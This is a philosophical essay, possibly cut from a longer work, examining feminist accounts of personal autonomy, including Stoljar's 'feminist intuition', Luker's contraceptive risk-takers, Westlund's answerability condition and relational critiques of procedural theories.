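Edith's deference is still autonomous on Friedman's theory, as it is on Christman's. Natalie Stoljar thinks that feminists have reason to reject any theory with this result. Her article "Autonomy and the Feminist Intuition" (2000) begins from what she calls the feminist intuition, that "preferences influenced by oppressive norms of femininity cannot be autonomous" (quoted in Lee 2022, *Normative Competence, Autonomy, and Oppression*). If the intuition is right, and women with such preferences can pass every procedural test, then passing those tests isn't enough for autonomy.

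A philosopher who invents a deferential wife can stipulate that she passes the procedural tests of autonomy. Stoljar instead looked for real women who passed them, and found her examples in a book about contraception.

### Luker's contraceptive risk-takers

In *Taking Chances: Abortion and the Decision Not to Contracept* (1975), Kristin Luker studied women who had unwanted pregnancies and then abortions although they could freely obtain contraceptives. Lee explains that the pregnancies did not result from ignorance or from a lack of skill or access. Luker set out to challenge the easy conclusion that the women were irrational. In her account, they had bargained with themselves over the benefits and drawbacks of contraception and decided to take the risk.

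The norms the women mentioned in interviews help explain what they were weighing. Some gave them reasons to avoid contraception. If a woman shouldn't have an active sex life, and it is unseemly for her to plan for sex or initiate it, then taking precautions means admitting to something shameful. Other norms gave pregnancy a value it would not otherwise have had. These included the ideas that childbearing makes a woman worthier, that only women who can have children are worth marrying, and that it is normal for a woman to bargain for marriage by proving her fertility to her partner or his family.

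Luker's defence of the women belongs to rational choice theory, which is about whether people pursue their goals sensibly, whatever the goals are. Stoljar asked whether the goals were the women's own. She could agree that the women had reasoned well and still hold that they had reasoned from "oppressive and misguided norms" internalised through their upbringing as girls.

The study is limited evidence for her purpose. Luker was explaining unwanted pregnancies, so her subjects don't represent women who took the same chances and did not conceive. They also described their reasons afterwards, when a half-considered habit can look like a decision. And they ended their pregnancies, so any worth they saw in motherhood did not outweigh everything else.

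### Five procedural conditions

Lee lists the conditions that Stoljar took from procedural theories: counterfactual conditions, internal coherence, endorsement, self-knowledge and the absence of inhibiting factors. Stoljar argued that Luker's subjects would satisfy all five.

The counterfactual condition is Christman's no-resistance condition. A girl who learns that decent women don't plan for sex will often also learn to respect the people who teach her this. She has no more reason to resist than Benson's student had to resist the norms of the fashion industry.

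A risk-taker can meet the coherence condition too, though it looks harder to satisfy. She may want to avoid pregnancy and also be drawn to what a pregnancy would prove, but these desires conflict without contradicting each other, and bargaining with oneself is a normal way to handle such a conflict. Her beliefs also meet Christman's standard of minimal rationality, since a woman can consistently believe that respectable women don't carry contraceptives, that having children makes a woman worthier, and that she probably won't conceive this month.

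If she accepts these norms, she can also endorse her own reluctance to take precautions. She may even be glad that she is not the sort of woman who plans. Her reflection may also be uninhibited in Christman's sense, since nobody has drugged her, threatened her or kept her from learning how contraception works.

Self-knowledge is the most doubtful of the five conditions. Luker's subjects could name considerations that had influenced them, which suggests that they understood themselves fairly well. But suppose that a woman avoids contraception because buying it would mean admitting to herself that she expects to have sex. She is hiding something from herself, or trying to, so a proceduralist could say, without judging norms of femininity, that she fails this condition. Stoljar can concede this and still show that the procedural conditions are insufficient, because she needs only one woman who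 satisfies them all and still provokes the intuition.

Proceduralists can respond by adding conditions. *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, for instance, defends content-neutral conditions that cover a person's past, present and future, and claims that these can reveal oppressive socialisation without limiting what the person may value. Stoljar's argument can't show in advance that such conditions would fail, because it deals only with the ones she examined.

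Martin (2024), in *Toward An Expressivist View of Women's Autonomy*, gives a more general reason to expect procedural conditions to miss something. Proceduralists usually treat social conditions as causes that help or hinder reflection, so they tend to look for external coercion. Christman's example of a woman whose autonomy is diminished by oppression, for example, is someone who has been denied all education and punished for being curious. Cultural meanings, however, supply the terms in which a woman thinks about herself, so they can affect her conclusions without impairing her ability to reach them. Martin cites Joel Anderson and Axel Honneth's example of a man who will find it hard to value being a stay-at-home father if people around him treat the phrase as a euphemism for being unemployed. Nobody has prevented him from reflecting, but his problem is hard to explain without mentioning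 what the phrase means to people.

### False norms and the capacity to recognise them

Stoljar concluded that the fault lies in the content of the norms. In her view, women who accept the norm that motherhood makes them worthier believe something false, and they cannot see that it is false because they have internalised the norm. She calls the ability they lack normative competence, and Lee describes it as a skill that requires true beliefs and critical reflection on one's decisions.

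This diagnosis combines a claim about falsity with a claim about incapacity, and the two can give different results. Suppose Edith is wrong to believe that wives should defer. If acting on a false and oppressive norm is enough to make a preference non-autonomous, then neither Edith's preference nor Clara's is autonomous. But if a person loses autonomy only when she is unable to recognise that the norm is false, Edith's preference may be autonomous. She has heard the case against deference from friends and thought about it, and she might one day find it convincing. Clara is much more likely to lack this ability, because her parents made sure that she never met a woman who lived differently.

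Stoljar describes her theory as strongly substantive, which suggests that false content is enough to make a value non-autonomous. Yet competence is ordinarily a matter of what someone can do. Benson, who had earlier defended an account of normative competence, insisted that competent people can still value what is bad. By competence he meant a person's ability to recognise the standards that apply to her conduct, appreciate them and use them in deciding what to do. He held that these standards come from the people and institutions in her life, and did not require them to be objectively correct.

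Benson's student seems to meet this requirement. She knows the fashion industry's standards well and constantly applies them to herself. Stoljar raises this difficulty in her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, and it helps explain why her own account requires true beliefs. If competence were only the ability to apply prevailing norms, a woman could be fully competent in norms that demean her. Benson saw part of the problem. He argued that exercising competence can be self-destructive where most of the available norms belittle women, and he recommended consciousness-raising so that women could develop alternatives together. But calling the student incompetent before she has any such alternatives requires a standard that neither she nor the people around her accept, and Stoljar uses the truth about women's worth as that standard.

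### Self-respect, objective interests and reasons for acting

Hill had already traced the deferential wife's fault to what she believes about herself. In his analysis, a servile person either misunderstands her moral rights or places too little value on them. A woman who knew she was her husband's equal and decided for a good reason to put his career first would not be servile. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes this as a strong substantive account, on which the wife lacks autonomy because she makes the moral mistake of failing to treat herself as a moral equal.

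Hill's diagnosis explains why two women can make the same sacrifice and only one seem servile. It is less clear whether the diagnosis also explains a loss of autonomy. Hill asked a moral question, and a mistake about one's moral status is a good answer to it. A theorist of autonomy must also show that someone who makes this mistake is not governing herself.

Susan Babbitt argued in a 1993 article that the wife could not solve her problem just by thinking and correcting faulty beliefs. Babbitt imagined the wife with all the advantages of the political philosopher John Rawls's ideal reasoner, including full information, skill in choosing means to her ends, and a vivid grasp of the consequences. Even then, Babbitt thought, the wife would choose deference, because being inferior to men is part of her social and historical identity. Babbitt held that a life of autonomy is in the wife's objective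 interest, but that she could choose it only after a conversion, when habitual servility no longer defined her sense of who she is.

If Babbitt is right, tests that rely on imagined reflection face a problem, because improving the wife's reflection would not change the result. But conversion is an awkward remedy, because the wife's approval of her new self would not show that her old values had been alien to her. Beth, too, was enthusiastic about the values her dean had secretly given her. Babbitt can reply that the wife, unlike Beth, ends up with what is objectively good for her. Babbitt's argument then depends on a claim about the wife's good, and people can govern themselves while neglecting their own good.

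Charles (2006), in *The Limits of 'Autonomy' for Feminist Theory*, thinks critics misdescribe what strong substantive theories forbid. Friedman and Meyers complain that these theories rule out certain choices. Charles replies, using Benson's early work as her example, that the restriction applies to a person's beliefs and reasons. A woman can autonomously shave her legs or wear make-up, but according to Benson she can't autonomously act on an internalised belief that her worth as a person depends on being attractive to men. Charles also rejects the charge that such theories portray oppressed women as helpless victims, since Benson allowed that a woman could lack autonomy in this respect but still exercise it elsewhere, such as in choosing a career.

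Charles once doubted that any theory of autonomy would serve feminists well, because she believed that all such theories value reason over emotion and turn self-government into self-regulation. She later defended her own strong substantive account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites as an example of the view that nobody can autonomously prefer slavery or subservience.

Stoljar's position is more plausible given her earlier point about reasons. Two women might take the same contraceptive risk, one because she thinks a pregnancy would make her a real woman and the other because contraception spoils her enjoyment of sex. We can judge them differently, since only the first acts on a false norm about her worth. Edith might likewise defer because she thinks women count for less, or because she believes a household needs one decision-maker and doesn't care which spouse it is. On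 this version of the theory, we can't judge her preference until we know her reason for it.

### Self-rule and right-rule

Benson's distinction between self-rule and right-rule is a problem for all of these accounts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the charge is that strong substantive theorists count people as autonomous only when their choices are morally correct or coincide with their objective interests. A miser may have learned from his father the false belief that a person is worth what he owns, but most people would say that the miserliness is his own.

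Stoljar can answer that she objects to more than a false belief. Luker's subjects, she says, were unable to perceive that the norms were false, and someone in that position can't correct her own course, whereas the miser presumably could correct his. We already accept something similar about delusions. A man who is certain that his neighbours are poisoning him may reason carefully from that belief, but we hesitate to say he is governing himself, because no evidence would change his mind.

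This is her best reply, and it depends mostly on incapacity. A woman who understands the objections to a demeaning norm, could be persuaded by them, and accepts the norm anyway would then be mistaken but autonomous. Stoljar would also need evidence of incapacity in the other cases. A woman's continued belief in the norm after reflection can't be that evidence, since people keep many false beliefs they could give up. Christman's demand that we know independently what prevents self-understanding also applies here. Someone would have to show that women who have internalised these norms are less responsive to arguments and experience than other people are when one of their values is challenged.

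She could instead argue that these norms are special because of their content. A norm that ranks a woman below other people may weaken her confidence that her own judgment should decide how she lives, while a belief that money measures worth need not do this to the miser. That may well be true, but this ties the loss of autonomy to the woman's attitude towards herself. A theorist could require such confidence for autonomy without first establishing which norms are false.

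### Whether the women had internalised the norms

Someone who accepts Stoljar's principle can still question whether it applies to the women she discussed. In *Dupes of Patriarchy*, Sperry (2013) objects that Stoljar and Anita Superson, who makes a similar argument about "deformed desires", judge women's autonomy from abstract generalisations. Sperry distinguishes six ways a choice can be related to such desires, with different implications for the chooser's autonomy. Telling them apart requires finding out how a particular woman made her decision, given her social setting at the time.

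Luker's interviews illustrate the difficulty. In a passage that Lee quotes, Sperry points out that a woman might have risked pregnancy either because she believed that fertility would make her a real woman or because she knew that the men she could marry believed this. In the first case she has internalised the norm, while in the second she is bargaining with people who have. Women in the 1960s had strong economic and social reasons to marry, and anyone who wanted a husband had to deal with men's values whether she shared them or not. One interviewee stopped using contraception because the burden of responsibility kept her from enjoying sex, which Sperry reads as a protest against deformed desires. Other women seem simply to have liked taking risks.

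In *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?*, Khader makes the same point about a teenage girl who leaves school to marry the man her parents have chosen. There are no decent jobs for girls who finish school, and marriage offers some economic security. The girl may dream of a career and still conclude that refusing is too risky. Khader notes that most substantive theorists object to internalising oppressive norms and not merely to acting on them, but she thinks outsiders find it hard to tell the difference, especially when they already associate tradition with thoughtlessness. A person can also do both, since the girl might be right that marriage is her safest option and also believe that it is wrong for women to earn money.

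Stoljar should reply that her claim was always conditional. A woman's preference is not autonomous if she has internalised a false and oppressive norm and acts on it, but this claim does not cover a woman who merely works around the norm. Lee accepts most of Sperry's criticism and thinks that Stoljar may have treated the risk-takers unfairly, but still finds the theory useful for women who have internalised their oppression. According to Lee, even Sperry accepts that some of Luker's subjects may have done so.

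Sperry concludes that the need to examine people's inner decision-making favours a procedural or weak substantive account, but her argument doesn't establish this. We might examine a woman's thinking to find out whether she believes that childbearing makes her worthier, and then judge her preference by the content of that belief. Proceduralists face uncertainty too, since Christman's test depends on how a person would react to a history she may never have considered. The objection does show that we can't infer a lack of autonomy from behaviour that fits an oppressive norm. It also weakens Luker's study as support for Stoljar, because the study shows which norms the women mentioned but doesn't always show whose norms they were.

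### Men who accept oppressive norms

Lee's main objection concerns the dominant partner in such relationships. Meyers describes a man who has absorbed a macho culture in which he is expected to dominate his wife, sometimes by beating her. He respects himself for living up to this role, and his upbringing has blinded him to his own cruelty. Like the contraceptive risk-taker, he has a false belief about his worth and can't see that it is false. On Stoljar's theory, therefore, both lack normative competence and are non-autonomous.

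Lee finds it implausible that a man who beats his wife and a woman who accepts a norm against contraception are equally autonomous. The man has power over his wife and can expect society to tolerate his use of it. If he stopped beating her, people might think him soft. A woman who uses contraception may get a reputation for sleeping around and damage her chances of marriage, so she has more to lose by abandoning the norm than he does. Lee concludes that he is more autonomous than she is, and that others may therefore hold him liable for what he does.

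The comparison is not entirely faithful to Luker's study. Parts of it describe the risk-taker as a woman who feels pressure to defer to her husband about contraception, whereas many of the norms in Luker's interviews concern women who are not yet married. This difference makes the woman look more constrained than Luker's subjects may have been, but it doesn't defeat the objection.

Stoljar can accept that both preferences are non-autonomous and still explain the difference. Her claim is about local autonomy, the autonomy of particular preferences, while Lee asks what makes a person autonomous overall and appeals to social standing, burdens and other people's power. A man can have great freedom and still beat his wife because of a value he never had the means to question. It would be odd for Stoljar to deny that his preference is non-autonomous, because if false norms undermine autonomy when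 they lower a person's view of herself, she has to explain why they don't when they inflate it.

The more troubling consequence is that the husband might be excused. Susan Wolf suggests that people who couldn't help acquiring the mistaken values of their society, such as slaveowners and male chauvinists, may bear less responsibility for acting on them. To avoid excusing the husband, Stoljar would have to say that a man can be responsible for acting on a value he doesn't hold autonomously. Lee admits that we could hold the husband liable without deciding whether he is autonomous, but thinks this would leave out the importance of his social position.

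### Feminists who do not share the intuition

The first premise of Stoljar's argument rests on an intuition that many feminist philosophers don't share. Narayan's minimal standard would count most of Luker's subjects as autonomous. Meyers, like Friedman and Westlund, thinks that women can autonomously accept subordination, and she applies this even to female genital cutting. She writes that some women who undergo it conclude that cultural cohesion, or marrying and having children, matters more than bodily integrity. She thinks we would need far more agreement about values than we have before we could say that none of these women chose autonomously.

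Khader finds the suggestion that oppressed people are less autonomous than dominant ones "intuitively noxious". She cites Patricia Hill Collins, Maria Lugones and Narayan for the idea that oppression can make people especially aware of how their society works and how they can assert themselves in it. She also compares a girl who has internalised the belief that women should not earn money with a boy who has internalised the belief that he should earn it because he is a boy. Socialisation produced both beliefs. If socialisation as such destroys autonomy, nobody is autonomous, and it becomes unclear why we should value autonomy.

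Stoljar can say that the girl's belief differs from most of what children learn because it is a false norm of femininity, so she does not need to blame socialisation as such. The boy's belief would then also be non-autonomous if he can't see what is wrong with it, as with the macho husband. She could reply to the wider disagreement that some of the dissenters are worried about consequences. Khader fears that once theorists call poor women's choices non-autonomous, development agencies will feel entitled to ignore them. Someone can share that fear and still have the intuition about a particular preference, if calling it non-autonomous does not by itself give anyone the right to override it. But Narayan and Friedman also offer definitions of autonomy on which the intuition is false, and Stoljar can't refute them by appealing to the intuition again.

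Stoljar's explanation also seems not to account for the intuition in one case. Martin discusses a university student who appeared in violent and degrading pornography and told interviewers that the work made her feel strong, independent and in control. Many people will feel that a misogynistic culture influenced her choice in a way that compromises her autonomy. Yet the values she mentions are good, and together they closely resemble an ideal of autonomy. Martin calls this thwarted autonomy, because the student pursues the right value by means that reinforce women's subordination.

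Stoljar could answer that the student is right to value strength but has a false belief about what female strength consists in. To defend this answer, Stoljar would have to extend the theory from norms about a woman's worth to mistaken ideas about how to realise a good value. Almost everyone has some such ideas, and most of them do not seem to threaten self-government.

### A survey of lay judgments

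Philosophers have mostly tested the intuition on one another, but Chakrabarty, Feiertag, McCallion and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Preferences*, asked lay people about a story in which a woman endures domestic violence. Respondents often thought that she had adaptive attitudes (roughly, attitudes adjusted to her circumstances), but tended to regard them as rational, free and reflective of her identity. The researchers also asked what the right course of action was and who was to blame, and found some tendency to blame the woman. Respondents' gender and political orientation affected these judgments, but changing the story's cultural setting did not.

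Findings like these matter if a philosopher claims to be describing a concept that everybody shares. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Jurisprudence* makes this point about philosophers of law, who sometimes appeal to intuitions that "we all" have without checking whether we do. The survey is a reason to be less confident that all competent speakers find it obvious that a woman who accepts abuse can't be acting freely. The result for cultural setting also bears on Khader's worry that people are quick to see thoughtlessness in other people's traditions, though one story can't show that they never do so.

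The survey is weaker evidence against Stoljar herself. She calls her intuition feminist and need not claim that the general public shares it. Her principle concerns women who act on oppressive norms of femininity. But a woman may endure violence because she has nowhere to go or fears what her husband will do if she leaves. Respondents who had such reasons in mind could call her rational and free, yet agree with Stoljar about a woman who stays because she thinks wives deserve to be beaten. Respondents may also have used "free" to mean only that she made a choice. Some people may be more willing to call a victim free because they already blame her.

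Stoljar might add that if oppressive norms are as widespread as feminists believe, the public has absorbed them too, so its verdicts are unreliable. She should use this reply sparingly, because if everyone who lacks the intuition is assumed to have the same blindness as the women in the examples, no disagreement could ever count against the intuition. The feminists who dissent have also examined these norms as critically as anyone.

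No survey could settle whether a norm about women's worth is false, or whether acting on a false norm is a failure to govern oneself. But a better-targeted survey could help identify what people who share the intuition are responding to. It would keep the woman's options and decision the same, and vary only whether she believes the norm herself or goes along with it because other people do.

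## Can self-respect or answerability draw the line without prescribing values?

Several philosophers agree with Stoljar that some women lose autonomy because they can't see what is wrong with the norms they live by, or can't trust their own judgment. But they deny that accepting a norm with false content is enough by itself to take away autonomy. They hope to explain what the deferential wife lacks without listing values that nobody can hold autonomously.

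### JoJo and the ability to see what is right

JoJo, the tyrant's son, comes from Wolf's (1987) argument about moral responsibility in *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*. Wolf considered the theory that people are responsible for actions that express their deepest or "real" selves. JoJo meets this condition, since he endorses the cruel desires he acts on. If we object that his father made him that way, we seem to require responsible people to have created themselves, which nobody can do. Wolf instead required sanity, which includes the ability to tell right from wrong. JoJo can't recognise cruelty as wrong, whereas most other people can, even though they didn't create themselves either.

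Under Wolf's condition, the verdict on the deferential wife depends on whether she is able to recognise that her interests matter as much as her husband's, even if she never does. Edith probably has this ability, and Clara may not. Both women remain free to value deference. But a defender of patriarchal marriage would say that the rebellious wife is the one who can't see what is right.

JoJo is also a less reliable example than his fame suggests. Wolf relied on what she took to be our pre-theoretical intuitions about him, but *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility* (2010) reports that experimental data on people's actual intuitions do not seem to support her. Even readers who share Wolf's intuition may be judging whether JoJo is to blame rather than whether his acts are his own. His childhood plausibly excuses him to some extent, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns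 against concluding that his acts are not the product of his own agency. His cruelty might be his own in the same way as the miser's love of money.

Few philosophers have defended Wolf's kind of condition as a theory of autonomy, although it is popular as a theory of responsibility. Knutzen (2020) is an exception. In *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy*, he argues that autonomy consists mainly in being able to discover and pursue what really matters, and that whether a person's values are her own is secondary. On this view, JoJo and Clara lack something central to autonomy even if their values express them perfectly. Knutzen argues that the view is compatible with liberal politics. Even if it is, he can't use it to show that Clara's deference is alien to her, because he doesn't think alienness is the main problem.

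JoJo would fail Wolf's test but pass the one in Benson's early theory of normative competence, which doesn't appeal to objective morality. At his father's court, JoJo knows the standards that apply to him and acts on them skilfully. The wife in Hill's example would probably pass Benson's test too, because she knows exactly what her husband and their circle expect of a good wife. Benson later revised the theory, partly because he wanted to keep autonomy distinct from moral responsibility.

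### Trusting one's own judgment

A person can know what others expect of her and reason well about it, yet have no faith in her own conclusions. Veltman and Piper (2014), in *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender*, observe that an oppressive upbringing can damage a person's concern for herself as well as her ability to reflect. In accounts summarised by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Govier, McLeod and Benson all hold that autonomy requires some such attitude toward oneself, but they differ on what it must involve.

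Govier's condition, self-trust, is the easiest for a proceduralist to accept because it doesn't restrict anyone's values. She requires self-trust because a person can act on her own reflection only if she relies on it, and to do this she needs a sense of her basic competence and worth that survives criticism. Govier discusses victims of rape and incest, who tended to blame themselves afterwards and to lose confidence in their own judgment.

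McLeod requires more for autonomy, including self-trust, which she defines as optimism about one's own competence and moral integrity. Her main examples come from medicine. In one, Anna was in turmoil after a miscarriage at six weeks but felt unable to put her emotions into words. McLeod attributes this partly to other people, who tend not to regard such an early loss as a reason for grief and tell women that it was "a blessing in disguise". She also holds that self-trust must be justified, so a person who overestimates her competence lacks the kind that autonomy requires. Finally, she thinks that acting autonomously involves trying to meet moral responsibilities to oneself.

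A 1994 article by Benson describes a woman who is excitable, imaginative and passionate, and prone to emotional outbursts in public. Her husband, a physician, treats her temperament as a sign of instability, and she comes to believe that she is going mad. She grows helpless and disoriented and loses her sense of her own worth. Benson stresses that her reasoning remains intact. She has accepted the view of a respected profession on the word of someone she trusts with good reason, so she doesn't resist the process. He concludes that she lacks autonomy because she no longer regards herself as competent to answer for what she does.

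Christman's 1991 test would have trouble detecting a problem in this woman's case, since she does not resist and nothing obviously clouds her reflection. His later test might do better, because an adequate description of how she came to doubt herself would mention that her husband mistook a temperament for an illness, and she would probably repudiate the doubt if she knew this. But Benson's objection also concerns the rest of her conduct. Someone who thinks she is mad may stop treating anything she does as hers to defend, including choices about friends or work whose histories are blameless. Each of her values could then pass a test that examines them one at a time, even though she no longer sees herself as able to answer for them.

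Unlike the physician's wife, the deferential wife is proud of how she lives. Her pride doesn't settle the matter, since a person can rank her own interests last and still consider herself an excellent judge of how to run a home. Benson's condition requires only that she think herself fit to answer for her conduct by standards she believes others may properly apply to her. She would meet it if she felt entitled to reply when a neighbour asked why she gave up her friends. Govier would ask whether she relies on her own conclusions or waits to hear what her husband thinks of them.

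McLeod's verdict depends on how much worth the wife must attribute to herself. If she only has to believe that she has some worth, she can pass while thinking that her husband has more. If she must regard herself as his moral equal, she fails, but so does everyone who sincerely believes in a natural hierarchy with herself near the bottom. McLeod would then exclude a whole family of values by requiring an attitude incompatible with them, and her account would differ little in practice from Hill's diagnosis of servility. Benson's weaker condition remains distinct from Hill's, but a proud and articulate wife easily satisfies it.

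### Two women who accept subordination

Benson's definition mentions answering for one's conduct. Andrea Westlund makes this the centre of her theory, set out in a 2009 article. In *Narrative Self-Understanding and Relational Autonomy*, a symposium commentary on that article, Benson (2011) quotes her condition for autonomy as a disposition to hold oneself "answerable to external critical perspectives" on the commitments that guide one's actions.

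Westlund reached this condition by criticising Michael Bratman, who tried to stop the regress of higher-order desires with self-governing policies, which are settled commitments about which desires to act on. Bratman thought these policies represent a person's own standpoint because they help to unify her as an agent over time. Westlund considered someone who adopts a strict exercise policy because she is depressed about her weight. The policy may organise her life for years, yet a friend could still say, "That's the depression speaking, not you!" Similarly, some people have a policy of deferring to another person, and their only grounds for the policy are themselves deferential. If we ask a wife who defers in this way why she does what her husband wants, she gives his reasons, and if we ask why his reasons should decide the matter, she again tells us what he thinks.

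Westlund compares two imaginary fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate position in their families and society. One is prepared to respond to other people's criticisms, even if she finds the arguments unconvincing, and the other is not. Westlund regards only the responsive woman as self-governing, although the two hold the same values and may live the same way.

The required disposition is fairly modest. A person doesn't have to critically examine every desire or win the argument, and her critics may be imaginary. She may also refuse to explain herself to people who have no business asking, because Westlund is concerned only with legitimate challenges. But the disposition is more than an ability. Christman suggested in the same symposium that the unresponsive woman simply lacks the competence to sort through her reasons. Westlund replied that a deeply deferential person may be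 able to examine objections and construct arguments without expecting it of herself. To be self-governing, she would also have to feel that she owes an answer.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy predicts that Hill's wife will almost certainly fail this test. Westlund's own reply in the symposium is more cautious, saying the verdict depends on how deep the deference goes. The wife isn't autonomous if she hears every challenge as addressed through her to her husband, but she may be autonomous, despite her low view of her interests, if she can be drawn into defending her way of life as her own. One small clue is a passage from Hill, quoted by Knutzen, in which the wife says no one is trampling on her rights, because she is glad and proud to serve. She evidently takes the complaint to be about her, and speaks for herself. But we don't know whether she would feel any need to say more if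 someone pointed out that people can be glad to give up what others have no right to take.

Edith passes, since she has argued about deference with friends who disagreed. Clara is harder to judge. Stoljar objected in her commentary that people learn to answer for themselves through education, open debate and contact with other views, which oppressed women often lack. Such a woman may never develop the disposition, or may never have occasion to show it. Westlund thought that most cultures are varied enough to provide some basis for criticism. Even in a culture that isn't, she was willing to say that a person who would respond to a challenge but never meets one is still self-governing. She pointed out that most of us have deeply held values that nobody has ever questioned, and we don't regard them as alien for that reason. This seems right, but it brings back a problem with Christman's test,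 because to judge Clara we would have to know how she would respond to questions that her parents made sure nobody asked.

### Is holding oneself answerable a neutral requirement?

Westlund calls her account formal, meaning content-neutral. Benson doubts that it can remain so, because holding oneself answerable in an actual situation means applying to oneself a standard for which criticisms one ought to answer. People disagree about when anyone owes an answer and which challenges are legitimate, and Westlund has to take some view on which ones are. Benson adds that a person won't take on the role of answering unless she already thinks herself competent and worthy to do so. He accepts that this makes his own account weakly substantive, but denies that it is perfectionist, since a person can consider herself fit to answer without believing in liberal equality.

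Christman questioned why the theory requires answerability at all. If the requirement is meant to ensure that people have thought through their commitments, a cleverly programmed machine could ask the questions, and relations between people would not be essential. If it is meant to ensure that people stand in a certain relation to one another, the theory relies on an ideal of social life that reasonable people can reject.

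Westlund answers that a person must function in a certain way but needn't approve of doing so. Someone who rejects the idea that she ever owes anyone an explanation still meets the condition if she holds herself answerable for that opinion. Proceduralists make a similar demand, since a theorist who defines autonomy by reflective endorsement doesn't require people to endorse the definition. Westlund also says that she began from self-government, rather than a picture of the good life, and found that it involves responding to others. She concedes, however, that formal and weakly substantive theories may differ less than philosophers have supposed, because severe self-doubt would disable the competences that almost every theory requires.

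Benson is right about the label, because Westlund's account includes a normative requirement and is therefore weakly substantive. Her reply does answer the charge of perfectionism, with one exception. A wife can believe that wives should obey without question and can answer for that belief. But if she refers every objection to her husband, even objections to this belief, she no longer meets Westlund's condition. On this account, then, no one can fully live by the ideal of unquestioning obedience autonomously. The exclusion is narrow and isn't specific to women, since it would also cover a soldier or party member who surrendered his judgment as completely.

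Stoljar raised a different difficulty about what the test measures. Both of Westlund's fundamentalist women treat their faith as essential to who they are, so it is implausible that only the responsive woman's values are authentically her own. Westlund accepted this, and now thinks that authenticity concerns a person's identity and that someone can have it without being autonomous. This concession matters because the debate began with the question of whether the contented slave and the deferential wife act on values of their own. Westlund can still say that the unresponsive woman doesn't govern herself, but she no longer claims that the woman's values aren't her own.

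### The confident defender of oppressive norms

Stoljar's main objection to answerability, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that it counts as autonomous the cases that prompted the feminist intuition. A woman who has wholly embraced oppressive norms will often have the confidence to defend them. Benson's student may think it proper for others to judge her appearance by the fashion industry's standards, and consider herself well able to answer for it on those terms. She then meets Benson's condition, and if she would also respond to criticism of the standards themselves, she meets Westlund's. More thorough indoctrination could even make a woman more likely to meet these conditions, if it left her readier to defend what she had learned.

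James Rocha raised the same objection in the symposium. He asked about women living under the Taliban who fervently believe in their own subordination and can defend it against any challenge. His other example was Clayton Bigsby, a character in a sketch by the comedian Dave Chappelle. Bigsby is a blind white supremacist who doesn't know that he is black. He has written many books defending his views and could go on defending them after learning the truth. Rocha thinks that such people suffer a grave harm, because their values undermine their self-respect, and that it is very hard to describe this harm if we call them autonomous.

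Westlund's reply, in the same symposium, shows that answerability takes more than winning arguments. She regards Bigsby as gripped by his values because he can't entertain the idea that they might be mistaken. An answerable person needs humility, an openness to finding that she can't defend a commitment after all. A wife who has a rehearsed answer to every objection but has never seriously listened to one would fail for the same reason. Westlund adds that this kind of damage may be more common than we would like to think, so her theory may exclude more people than Rocha supposed.

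This helps with fanatics, but it may exclude too many other people. Many people who oppose slavery can't seriously consider that it might be permissible, and nobody doubts that they govern themselves. Westlund could say that they need only listen, respond, and be willing in principle to reconsider, but the Taliban woman may be willing to do that too. A standard of humility high enough to exclude most confident defenders of subordination will also exclude many confident defenders of equality. If Westlund lowers it to include people with firm moral convictions, some women who calmly and attentively defend their own inferiority will pass.

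Westlund accepts that some will pass, and Edith is probably one of them. Oppressive influences may have shaped Edith's commitment, but it is now open to her own review, so it doesn't control her. Stoljar's supporters will reply that Edith reviews it using the ideas about women that she learned along with it. The chapter *Answerability* concludes more generally that being answerable may be enough for moral responsibility but not for autonomy, which also depends on external conditions. Westlund can agree that oppression harms women in ways her condition doesn't detect, as long as she denies that every such harm is a loss of self-government.

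### Acquiescence as an attempt at autonomy

Westlund's condition works best when critics have something useful to say. Martin describes a time when psychoanalysts regarded homosexuality as a disorder. A gay patient who was open to his analyst's challenge might have tried to become heterosexual, and understood himself less well as a result. Similarly, people have often treated women's reactions to misogyny as signs of a personal flaw. A woman who takes such criticism seriously may try to change herself when the fault lies in her society. Westlund asks only for responsiveness, so the patient could have rejected the diagnosis. But he would have needed another way to describe his feelings, and being willing to discuss them would not have given him one.

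Martin therefore looks at the means a society gives people for finding out what they want. Drawing on Hegel, she argues that people's desires and values are often vague at first, and that people discover what they are by acting on them and putting them into words, as a writer finds out what she thinks by writing an essay. In one of her examples, a person who cares about justice begins by posting on social media, decides this is too shallow, and joins a local activist group. Other people's interpretations and the practices available to her both affect the process. Joining a group may change what she wants as well as how she pursues it.

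On this view, a woman who outwardly conforms may be trying to express a wish to direct her own life. Besides the student who appeared in pornography, Martin's main illustration comes from Susan Bordo's study of anorexia. Bordo found that anorexic women associated freedom and self-control with the mind and with men, and neediness with the mature female body. Their self-starvation was partly a protest against what their culture told them about women. It was also self-defeating, because it damaged their health and left them fragile and absorbed in a narrow aim, much like the traditional ideal of femininity. Martin argues that Stoljar and Benson miss the protest when they say that such women have internalised false norms and can't recognise them as false. The women knew the prevailing norms well and were ambivalent about them.

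The view explains how someone can show initiative and judgment while damaging her own autonomy. It isn't neutral, since Martin describes the meanings that women have to work with as oppressive and criticises practices that erode participants' self-respect and self-trust. She leaves a full theory of autonomy for later work. She treats autonomy as an activity that people can do more or less well, but she doesn't say how well someone must do it to count as self-governing.

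An account like Martin's could also find a hidden bid for freedom in every act of submission. Martin guards against this by starting from what women say about themselves, though she doesn't treat their reports as final. The students and patients in her examples spoke of control and independence, but Hill's deferential wife speaks of serving her husband, and she tends not to form ambitions of her own that deference might express. Martin's account would cover her only if we learned something Hill doesn't tell us, such as that she had only ever seen women win respect by being admirable wives and that she set out to win it that way.

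## Does the contented slave lack autonomy because of his circumstances?

A contented slave could do well on most of the tests described so far. Suppose he has thought carefully about his life, trusts his own judgment, and listens to people who urge him to escape, then tells them why he would rather stay. Christman, Benson and Westlund would struggle to find a fault in his psychology. But Marina Oshana thinks his master's power to sell him tomorrow is enough to show that he isn't autonomous, whatever he feels about slavery and however he came to feel it.

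Oshana (1998), in *Personal Autonomy and Society*, argued against "internalist" theories, which look for autonomy only in a person's mind. She held that autonomy also requires certain relations to actually exist between a person and the people around her. In her 2006 book, *Personal Autonomy in Society*, she argued that control over one's motives and the freedom to carry out one's will are not enough for control over one's life.

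### Power as well as authority

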